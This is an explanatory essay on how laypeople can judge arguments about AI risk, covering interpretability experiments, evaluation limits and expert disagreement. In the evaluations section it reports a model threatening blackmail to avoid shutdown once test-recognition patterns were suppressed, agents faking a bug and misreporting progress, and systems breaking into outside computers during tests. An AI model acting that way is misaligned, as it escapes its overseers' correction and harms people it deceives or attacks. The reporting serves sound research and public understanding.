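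Another approach is to let people see some of the mechanism. Chatbots usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, but users normally see only one. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question. Some people saw the single answer first and others saw it last, and one of the two sets had similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Seeing ten answers made no statistically significant difference to trust or to how human the model seemed, but a study this small could detect only a large effect.

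In the interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. One participant saw ten conflicting answers to a logic puzzle and decided that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another found the variation lifelike. A third saw that all ten answers about the density of Jupiter agreed and inferred that the model might be drawing on a reliable source or database, which was a wrong idea of how it worked.

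Agreement among a model's answers is also a poor test of whether they are true. The puzzle asked which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she cannot have one, yet eight of the ten answers began by naming her. To interpret the answers properly, people needed to know that a model can repeat a mistake because its training made that mistake likely.

### Messages about AI catastrophe

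The warnings in these experiments concerned everyday mistakes, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a message about extinction. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

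The estimated mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between broad ranges and the median could only move by a whole range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

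These figures are weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The event also mixed several kinds of argument, so nobody can tell which changed people's minds.

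People also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares suggest this reflects greater clarity. The added confidence could also be an illusion of explanatory depth, since the survey did not ask anyone to explain why AI might be dangerous.

Experiments on catastrophic AI risk that compare explaining how the technology works with explaining what it does are hard to find. Such an experiment might teach one group how developers train a model, teach another what advanced systems might be able to do, and give a third an unrelated text. Comparing the groups' estimates of the danger would show which lesson was more persuasive, but not which produced better judgement. Ranney and Clark could compare opinions with a scientific consensus, and a doctor can check a chatbot's advice about prediabetes, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction.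 In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, half of the researchers who answered a similar question put the probability at 5% or less, while the mean was 16.2%. Experimenters would therefore have to score something else, such as whether people can tell a sound argument about AI from a faulty one.

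## What AI developers know, and what the public case about AI risk requires

People need to know which claims in an argument about AI specialists can support before they can tell whether the argument is sound. Specialists can describe in detail how they train a model and how it scores on tests, but they can say much less about how it produces a particular answer. Arguments about AI risk often depend on this gap in their knowledge.

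### The missing middle level

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the trellis and the amount of water, but not where each leaf goes. Developers likewise set the conditions for training but understand the resulting mechanisms poorly. Brewers worked for thousands of years without knowing about yeast, so Amodei overstates the case when he calls this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. It is more unusual that AI developers can't explain a system they have complete access to, down to copying every weight and repeating every calculation.

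AI developers know the bottom level of a model, which is arithmetic, and they learn about the top level, its behaviour, by testing it. They mostly don't know the level in between, which is what each group of numbers in the model does. A circuit diagram gives this kind of information about the parts of a phone.

Researchers first looked for this level in the network's individual units. In models that recognise images, they found a unit that detects cars partly by the wheels underneath. In language models, however, most units responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The explanation seems to be *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. Three lamps can represent only three things if each thing has its own lamp, but seven if each combination of lit lamps represents a different thing. Someone watching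 a single lamp would then learn very little about which thing is being represented.

Anthropic's researchers later used a mathematical technique to separate out more than 30 million of these combinations in one medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that current methods still don't fully explain many behaviours and are hard to apply to the largest models.

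### Finding a word that the model did not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) shows what researchers can now explain. It examines how Anthropic's Claude models answer questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

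After each of the network's layers, the model's state at a given word is a long list of numbers, *h*. The experiment went as follows:

1. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in *h* would alter the model's chances of producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts, so that they reflected the model's general tendencies and not one particular context. This gave every word its own pattern, *v*, in the numbers.
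2. They gave the model the sentence about webs and looked for these patterns in the middle layers. The pattern for "spider" was strongly active.
3. They exchanged the strengths of the patterns for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else alone. If "spider" has strength *s* and "ant" has strength *a*, the new list of numbers is *h* − (*s* − *a*)*v*(spider) + (*s* − *a*)*v*(ant).
4. They let the remaining layers run as usual. The model now answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

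A pattern can accompany a calculation without contributing to it, as a refrigerator's hum accompanies the cooling. The exchange tested whether the "spider" pattern contributed, and changing it changed the answer. But the pattern might also have contained a trace of the number 8, in which case the exchange would have altered the answer directly. To check, the researchers exchanged the patterns that represent the answers, and found that this changed the model's answer only in later layers. The model seems to have used "spider" first and arrived at the number afterwards.

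On 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with two larger models and 54% with a smaller one. The experiment meets Craver's strict standard for a mechanistic explanation better than a diagram of boxes would, because it identifies something inside the system and shows what it does. But it explains only one step in the process. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes a pattern such as "spider" to become active, and the exchange failed in nearly a third of trials even with the larger models.

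These word patterns also account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero.

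Knowing this much about the mechanism helped the researchers improve a model. They trained it on what to write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to perform the task. In tests where an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers suppressed 176 patterns for words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The test had only 27 cases and another AI model did the scoring, but this rise is good evidence that the training worked through those patterns.

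Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the patterns would be enough to catch a dangerous model. A harmful habit that training had reinforced many times might run without the patterns, as grammar does, and a plan might depend on an idea that no single word expresses. Anthropic also published comments by outside specialists in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the specialists, Neel Nanda, leads a team doing similar research at Google DeepMind, a competitor. He reproduced the main findings on a model from a different developer, which makes it unlikely that they are specific to Claude. He expects the method to give investigators useful ideas, but also to raise many false alarms and miss important things.

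*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers now supplement their evaluations with interpretability, which means looking inside a model, but that its advantage over simpler methods is unclear. In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and worried that reliable diagnosis would come too late.

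### What evaluations can establish

Since developers can't read a model's abilities or aims from its weights, they rely mainly on evaluations, which show what a model does when tested. A single success shows that a model can do something, but developers can't conclude that it never will, however many tests it completes without doing it.

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 health questions and finds no dangerous answers. A model that gives dangerous answers 0.3% of the time would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts, so the test cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a hundred of them asked a health question, a 0.3% rate would mean 21,000 dangerous answers a week. This calculation assumes that the test questions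 resemble the ones people really ask.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Gurnee and colleagues examined this in a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and read that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it started writing. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

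The model's good record therefore seems to have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged. Suppressing patterns may disturb a model in other ways, so we can't tell from the experiment how often it would blackmail anyone in a real office. But the experiment does show that looking inside a model can expose a weakness in an evaluation that you couldn't see from the results alone.

An AI system's performance on one task may also be a poor guide to its performance on others. An examiner who sees a student solve hard equations can assume that the student can count, because in people the two abilities go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that such assumptions fail for AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments,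 and no neutral way to weight them in a single score. Because an AI system reaches its results by different means from a person, they expect it to have a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses, which they call *strange intelligence*.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of software that labels photographs. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, but the software gives it an absurd label. Some critics concluded that the software had learned nothing real about the objects. Later experiments suggested that it was responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. They compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people are unintelligent.

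Their conclusion applies both to people who take a ridiculous mistake as proof that a system lacks impressive abilities elsewhere and to people who assume that a system with a high IQ score has the other abilities of a person with that score. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. However, models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so a score is usually some evidence of how a model will do on untested tasks, though not enough to rely on when a mistake would be dangerous.

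### Four premises of the argument for AI risk

A common argument for taking AI risk seriously has four premises, and they require different kinds of knowledge:

| Premise | Main evidence | What a layperson needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are becoming more capable | Tests and everyday use | What the systems do |
| They sometimes act outside their instructions | Incidents and experiments | What the systems did, and what people had told them to do |
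| Developers cannot verify a system's aims by inspecting it | Specialists' accounts of their own methods | Only that specialists do not understand the mechanism well |
| If a highly capable system had the wrong aims, the harm could be grave | Reasoning about what it could reach and who could stop it | What the systems could do, and how society would be affected |

People need hardly any knowledge of how AI works to understand the claim that its capabilities are growing. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks that take under ten minutes a year earlier. Readers can understand that comparison without knowing what a weight is, and knowing how the network's layers work would not tell them whether the trend will continue.

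The same is true of the claim that AI systems overstep their instructions. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that AI systems undergoing tests had broken into the computers of real outside organisations. To judge such a report, a layperson needs to know what the system's task was, what it did, and whether anyone had authorised it. How the system works becomes relevant when people argue about why it acted as it did. A system might break a rule because it misread the rule, because it put success at the task first, or because it had some lasting aim of its own, and its actions could look the same in all three cases. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions, only in somewhat artificial experiments. A break-in during a test is evidence that a system overstepped its instructions, but not that it wanted power.

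To understand the claim that developers cannot verify an AI system's aims, a layperson needs to know what experts are unable to check, not how the system works. Passengers who hear that nobody has managed to inspect an aircraft's wings can see why this matters without knowing any aerodynamics. But the layperson needs an accurate account of what experts can and cannot do. It is more accurate to say that researchers can trace some steps in some answers, but cannot yet examine a model and certify what it will try to do, than to say that "nobody has any idea how AI works", which the experiment with spiders and ants shows is false. Unlike most facts about how a technology works, this one may soon be out of date, so a voter who learned it in 2026 should check it again later.

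Whether the harm could be grave depends partly on the system's abilities and partly on its circumstances, such as whether it can move money or operate machinery, whether copies run on computers its developer doesn't control, and how quickly anyone would notice a problem. People who run banks, hospitals and power stations may know more about these circumstances than people who train models.

If all four premises are true, a system might have the wrong aims, and nobody could currently rule that out by inspection. This doesn't prove that any system does have the wrong aims, but it supports a modest conclusion, such as that developers should test powerful systems thoroughly and limit what those systems can access. A layperson can accept that conclusion without knowing any mechanism, because people routinely demand precautions against dangers that are possible but unproven.

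The stronger conclusion, that catastrophe is likely, also needs a premise about which aims training tends to produce. That premise concerns the part of the mechanism that specialists understand least. Amodei describes the arguments for it as vague and theoretical, and says he can sympathise both with people who find them compelling and with people who find them laughable. Anyone confident that training will produce harmless aims has the same difficulty, because they are also making a claim about what training does inside a model.

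### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people reject the case about AI risk because they think a language model only predicts the next word, and that a word predictor could not plan or deceive, let alone escape human control. The objection is appealing because it seems to replace fear with knowledge of how the model works. It is also broadly true that language models predict the next word, although post-training also rewards them for good answers.

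The trouble is that the description applies to any writer at all. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first word, multiplied by the probability of the second word given the first, and so on:

*P*(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

This identity holds for nonsense, a shopping list and a great mathematician's proof. The term "next-word predictor" describes the form of a system's output, but not how good its predictions are or what it must do to make them. As Yudkowsky's remark about Stockfish implies, a program that could always predict a chess champion's next move would have to play as well as the champion.

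Gurnee and colleagues found direct evidence that a language model does more than choose one word at a time. They gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night," to complete as a rhyming couplet. At the start of the second line, the pattern for "fight" was already active, and the line ended with "the coming fight". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended with "the morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed too, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one. They found the same general kind of word patterns in a model that had only been pre-trained, which suggests that learning to predict text was enough to produce them.

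Producing only words does little to limit what a model can do. Developers can connect it to software that treats some of those words as commands and carries them out, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

This reply refutes the objection, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. A description that sets no limit on capability is not evidence of great capability, and a system that plans a rhyme may have no lasting aims. More detailed descriptions do reveal some limits. A model passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many successive steps of calculation it can do per word. It can do more steps by writing out intermediate results and continuing from them, which is one reason developers have models work through hard problems in writing.

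The phrase "predicts the next word" helps people judge a chatbot's answers, but it is almost no help in judging how capable such systems could become. It explains why fluent text is weak evidence of knowledge. Had Mata's lawyers understood this, they would have known that a chatbot can produce a convincing court case that does not exist.

### What the sceptics dispute

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a stronger objection, which does not depend on belittling the technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. Organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new method, and they are slow to trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which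 depends largely on what people let it do. They argue that a system with bad aims would cause a catastrophe only if ordinary protections, such as restricted access, monitoring and audits, also failed.

This dispute is mainly about whether the harm could be grave, so a layperson can follow most of it without knowing how models work. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, which seems to count against a slow transformation, though casual use by millions of people, such as asking a chatbot for recipes, is different from a hospital or an army depending on one. The argument from restricted access looks weaker for systems that are good at breaking into computers, because they might gain access nobody granted them.

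Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report may not represent every contributor's views, but the involvement of both suggests that people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still work together on a common account of the evidence.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are more dismissive. In *The AI Con* (2025) they describe language models as machines that extrude synthetic text, and say readers imagine a mind behind it because they are used to text that people wrote. They regard predictions of doom as a form of hype, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive, and as a distraction from present harms such as the exploitation of workers. On this view, people fear AI largely because they do not know what it is.

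Anthropic's publicity offers some support for this view. When researchers told Claude not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the patterns for words such as "damn" and "failure" often became active. The publicity describes this as though Claude were recognising its own lapse, but in the research paper Gurnee and colleagues call that interpretation speculative. They acknowledge that the instruction itself might have activated the patterns, whether or not Claude lapsed. A reader who knows that a "thought" here means a pattern that makes a word more likely can see how much the publicity adds to the finding.

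But ignorance of the mechanism can also make people too calm. People who believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database have little reason to worry that it will behave unpredictably. Teaching people the mechanism does not reliably correct inflated beliefs either. Chen and colleagues' video on how language models work did not change which mental abilities people attributed to the models. Some of the people who know most about the mechanism, including Amodei, are among the most worried. Amodei also has a commercial interest in AI seeming powerful, as Bender and Hanna would point out, but that does not make his claims false.

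### Relying on experts who disagree

Most people will have to take the claim about developers' ignorance on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of trust in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that someone with good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim also has good reasons to believe the claim, even if they don't know the expert's reasons or couldn't understand them. Hardwig thought it was sometimes more rational not to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

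Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any one member. Similarly, no single engineer understands a smartphone at every level.

Hardwig's argument works well for the claim that developers cannot verify a model's aims by inspection, because the people who make this claim have tried to do it, and rival companies and academic researchers report similar limits. It works less well for the claim that training will probably produce dangerous aims, or that it probably won't. A layperson who trusts an expert is relying on evidence that the expert has. If no expert has strong evidence, a layperson who defers to the most confident one becomes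 confident without good reason.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: how the experts argue and answer one another, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He warned against simply counting the experts on each side. If ten people hold a view only because they accept whatever one teacher says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

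When experts disagree about AI, it helps to first identify which premise they disagree about. Amodei and Narayanan could agree that models are hard to inspect and still differ over how much damage a faulty one could do. Experts also know about different parts of the argument. A researcher who studies how models work internally is a good source on whether developers can verify a system's aims, but may know no more than other people about how quickly hospitals adopt new software.

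Track records are harder to use, because nobody has a record of predicting whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. But many experts also make smaller predictions with dates. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect important organisations to adopt AI slowly. People who can't follow the technical arguments can still check in 2027 whether independent evaluators confirm that the detection works, and how much control hospitals, banks and governments have handed to AI.
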